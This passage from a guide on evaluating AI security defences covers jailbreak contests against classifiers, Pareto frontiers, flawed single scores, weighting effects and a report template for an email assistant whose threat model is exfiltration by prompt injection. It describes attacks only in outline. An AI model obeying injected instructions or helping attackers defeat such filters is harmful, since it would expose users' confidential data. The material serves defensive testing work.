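The contest also changed from the two-stage round onwards. The organisers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their scoring guides, to practise on. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. Practice should have made attackers more successful, while the new rewards may have led them to abandon attacks that would have counted as serious successes under the old rules. Nobody can separate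 these effects from the effect of the classifiers. Randomly assigning people from the same pool to the four designs, with the same questions, rewards and guarded model, would give a cleaner comparison.

The choice of attackers also affected the results. No participant in the two-stage round found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the contest did find such jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final design has no such jailbreak on record, which is encouraging, but a different group of attackers might find one.

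### Ruling out options that are never best

Evaluators can rule out an option without deciding which measure matters most if another option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options left after removing all of these form the Pareto frontier.

If we take the 2026 figures at face value, the two-stage design beats both the previous system and the exchange classifier on every measure. The final design uses less computation and allows fewer successful attacks than the two-stage design but refuses more requests, so neither is better on every measure. The choice between them depends on whether an eightfold reduction in computation is worth 14 extra refusals per 100,000 requests.

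Here are four invented filters for the email assistant. The last column is the share of test scenarios in which an adaptive attacker succeeds.

| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Added delay | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% | 40 ms | 60% |
| B | 88% | 0.1% | 150 ms | 25% |
| C | 97% | 5% | 400 ms | 65% |
| D | 85% | 0.2% | 200 ms | 30% |

B beats D on all four measures, so the company can rule out D. A, B and C are on the frontier. C qualifies only because it detects two percentage points more than A, and it is the worst of the four on the other three measures. A supplier that advertised only detection rates could still present C as the best.

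If the company can't accept a false-positive rate above 0.5%, A and C are also ruled out, which leaves B. Before rejecting A, the testers should raise its threshold until it meets the limit and measure it again, because a comparison is only fair at matched false-positive rates.

The frontier can also change with sample size. If the testers used 40 scenarios, B's 25% means 10 breaches and D's 30% means 12, which is no real difference. D is still the worse option here because it is slower and detects less, but a gap of two scenarios isn't enough on its own to rule out an option.

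Leaving out a measure can make two different defences look equal. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examined cases in which an undefended Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed an instruction hidden in a text. With either SecAlign or DefensiveTokens as a defence, the model obeyed in at most 3% of these cases. But it handled the text correctly 54% of the time with SecAlign and only 27% with DefensiveTokens, which more often made it suppress the text. An assistant asked to translate an email should translate a suspicious sentence without obeying it, and a test that counts only successful attacks won't show whether the assistant left the sentence out.

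### Single scores

A single score puts every option in order, including those on the frontier. Du and colleagues compared defences on simulated telecoms tasks by a measure they call efficiency:

(utility under attack − attack success rate) / total tokens

The formula gives a completed task and a successful attack equal weight. The last column below shows the result when a successful attack has twice the weight. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeds.

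| Defence | Utility under attack | Attack success | Tokens (millions) | Efficiency | Attacks count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATION | 79.2% | 6.4% | 2.17 | 33.5 | 30.6 |
| Spotlighting | 78.0% | 31.7% | 1.63 | 28.4 | 9.0 |
| None | 80.6% | 42.3% | 1.63 | 23.5 | −2.5 |
| Twin Agent | 80.3% | 25.5% | 2.82 | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| DRIFT | 75.9% | 40.9% | 2.95 | 11.9 | −2.0 |

With equal weights, an agent with no defence scores better than seven of the ten defences in the full comparison. Twin Agent, which keeps outside text away from the part of the agent that can act, prevents two fifths of the successful attacks with almost no loss of utility, but it scores below the undefended agent because it uses more tokens. When attacks count double, the undefended agent falls from fourth place to tenth out of eleven, and Twin Agent rises from seventh to second. RATION, the paper's own system, comes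 first either way.

The last column also shows a fault in the formula. DRIFT has a lower value for utility minus attacks than no defence and uses more tokens, yet it gets the better score. When the numerator is negative, using more tokens brings the score closer to zero and so improves it.

The measure comes from *DRIFT* (2025), where the paper's own defence scored slightly lower than no defence (20.9 against 21.4). The defence cut attack success from 30.7% to 1.4% and slightly raised utility, but it used nearly three times as many tokens. Choosing the agent's tools in advance scored highest in that comparison (86.6) but lowest on the telecoms tasks (10.6), so a company can't assume that a score from one set of tasks applies to its own.

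Another common method is to rescale each measure so that the best option gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then take the average. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, did this for 13 guardrails and five measures: delay, memory use, false positives, attack success rate and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. The guardrail with the lowest attack success rate ranked last because it was slow and used a lot of memory, while a filter that let through 96% of attacks ranked ninth.

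On the survey's scales, a guardrail that did nothing would score about 0.68, higher than seven of the 13 guardrails, because it would get nearly full marks for delay, memory and false positives. If only attack success and false positives counted, one version of GuardReasoner would move from eleventh place to first.

### How weights and rescaling reverse a ranking

The four email filters show how easily this happens. The table gives their average rescaled scores under three schemes. The first weights all four measures equally. The second gives detection and delay 30% of the weight each, and false positives and adaptive attack success 20% each. The third uses equal weights again but adds a very poor Filter E, with 90% detection, 50% false positives, 100 ms of delay and 100% adaptive attack success.

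| Filter | Equal weights | 30/20/30/20 | Equal weights, with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | **0.70** | **0.83** |
| B | **0.74** | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| E | – | – | 0.31 |

B ranks first with equal weights, but shifting each measure's weight by five percentage points puts A ahead. Adding E also puts A ahead, even though E is worse than A on every measure. E raises the worst false-positive rate from 5% to 50%, so the rescaled gap between A's 2% and B's 0.1% almost disappears. It also raises the worst adaptive attack success rate from 65% to 100%, which cuts the rescaled gap between A and B on that measure by nearly half. A supplier could therefore improve its product's rank by adding a bad competitor to the test.

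Designers of general AI benchmarks have met the same problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the benchmark suite HELM first ranked models by win rate, or how often each model beat the others. A later version switched to average scores, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were in the comparison. But a developer can raise an average score by training for a few tasks, and would need gains across many tasks to raise a win rate.

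*PhysicsBench* (2026) warns that an average counts correlated measures twice, which gives them extra weight that is easy to miss. The guardrail survey does something similar by including two measures of how many attacks get through. *BenchScope* (2026), a study of language-model rankings, found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. The model that ranked first overall out of 4,576 ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

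### The case for a single score

A company has to pick a framework, and its choice implies some weighting of the measures even if nobody writes it down. People can challenge the weights if they are written down. A single score is also practical for comparing hundreds of candidates, or for a program that tunes a threshold automatically by optimizing one number.

The best weights use units that mean something outside the test, such as money. Suppose the company receives 10,000 harmless emails a day and each false alarm costs $2.50 to review. False alarms then cost $500 a day with Filter A and $25 with Filter B. Leaving delay aside, A is worth choosing only if it prevents at least $475 more harm a day than B. Even if the company doesn't know whether A does, it can discuss the question, which is hard to do with rescaled scores of 0.64 and 0.74.

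Some rankings survive changes to the scoring. *FinTrace* (2026) averaged nine measures to rank 13 models on financial tasks, then re-ranked them with each measure removed in turn. Five of the nine removals left the ranking unchanged, and using the median instead of the mean kept the same top five. Anyone who publishes a single score can run this check in minutes. *PhysicsBench* adds the sensible rule of using the score to select an option and the raw measures as evidence of how good it is.

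### Limits first, then resilience

For security, it is usually safer to limit response time and overhead to what users will accept and the budget allows, and then choose the most resilient option within those limits. A weighted average lets a fast filter with low overhead score well even if it stops almost no attacks. With limits, an option gets no extra credit for being faster than users need.

Sharma and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds in a similar way, seeking the highest detection rate on a set of jailbreaks while keeping false positives within several limits. For example, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations and 5 points on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The success rate of adaptive attacks is a better basis for the final choice between frameworks than the detection rate for known attacks.

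Suppose the email company allows at most 0.5% false positives and 250 ms of delay. B and D pass, and B is more resilient. The company should vary the limits to see whether the choice changes. If it allowed 2% false positives, A would also pass, but B would still be the most resilient. A delay limit of 100 ms would exclude everything except A, which has too many false positives. The company would then have to relax a limit, adjust a filter or find another product.

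Limits are partly arbitrary, and they treat a near miss like a complete failure. A filter with 0.6% false positives and 5% adaptive attack success would fail the test, although most companies would prefer it to B. The company should write down the limits before testing and look at near misses before it decides.

### A one-page report

The company needs the same facts about each option, whichever method it uses. The table shows how the email assistant's testers could report them on one page, following the protocol for repeated attacks. The figures are invented.

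| Item | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| **Threat model** | The attacker wants confidential files sent outside the company. A stranger sends one email and sees no reply. A rival knows the defences and makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. The test doesn't cover poisoned files or dishonest staff. |
| **Baseline** | The same assistant, model version, tools and scenarios, with all automatic defences off. |
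| **Operating point** | The input filter runs at the threshold used in live service. It detects 90 of 100 attacks and wrongly flags 18 of 900 harmless messages (2%). At one attack per 10,000 messages, fewer than 1% of flags are real. |
| **Repetitions** | 40 scenarios with 200 different attacks in each, a new seed for every attempt and no early stopping. |
| **Attack success, off → on** | Attempts: 30% → 0.5%. Scenarios breached within 10 attempts: 31 → 2 of 40. Within 200 attempts: 36 → 9 of 40. |
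| **Utility, off → on** | The assistant completes 90 → 81 of 100 ordinary requests. |
| **Overhead** | Added delay: median 0.2 s, 99th percentile 1.1 s. Computation: 12% more than the baseline. Review of false alarms: about 8 staff hours a day for 5,000 harmless messages. |
| **Repair time** | Last real incident: 53 hours to notice, 40 minutes to contain, six days to repair. Last drill with the filter off: 20 minutes to notice, 3 hours to restore service. |
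| **Uncertainty (95% intervals)** | Detection rate: 83% to 94%. False-positive rate: 1.3% to 3.1%. Scenarios breached within 200 attempts: 12% to 38%. Utility: between a gain of 1 point and a loss of 19. Repair times come from one incident and one drill, so they have no interval. |
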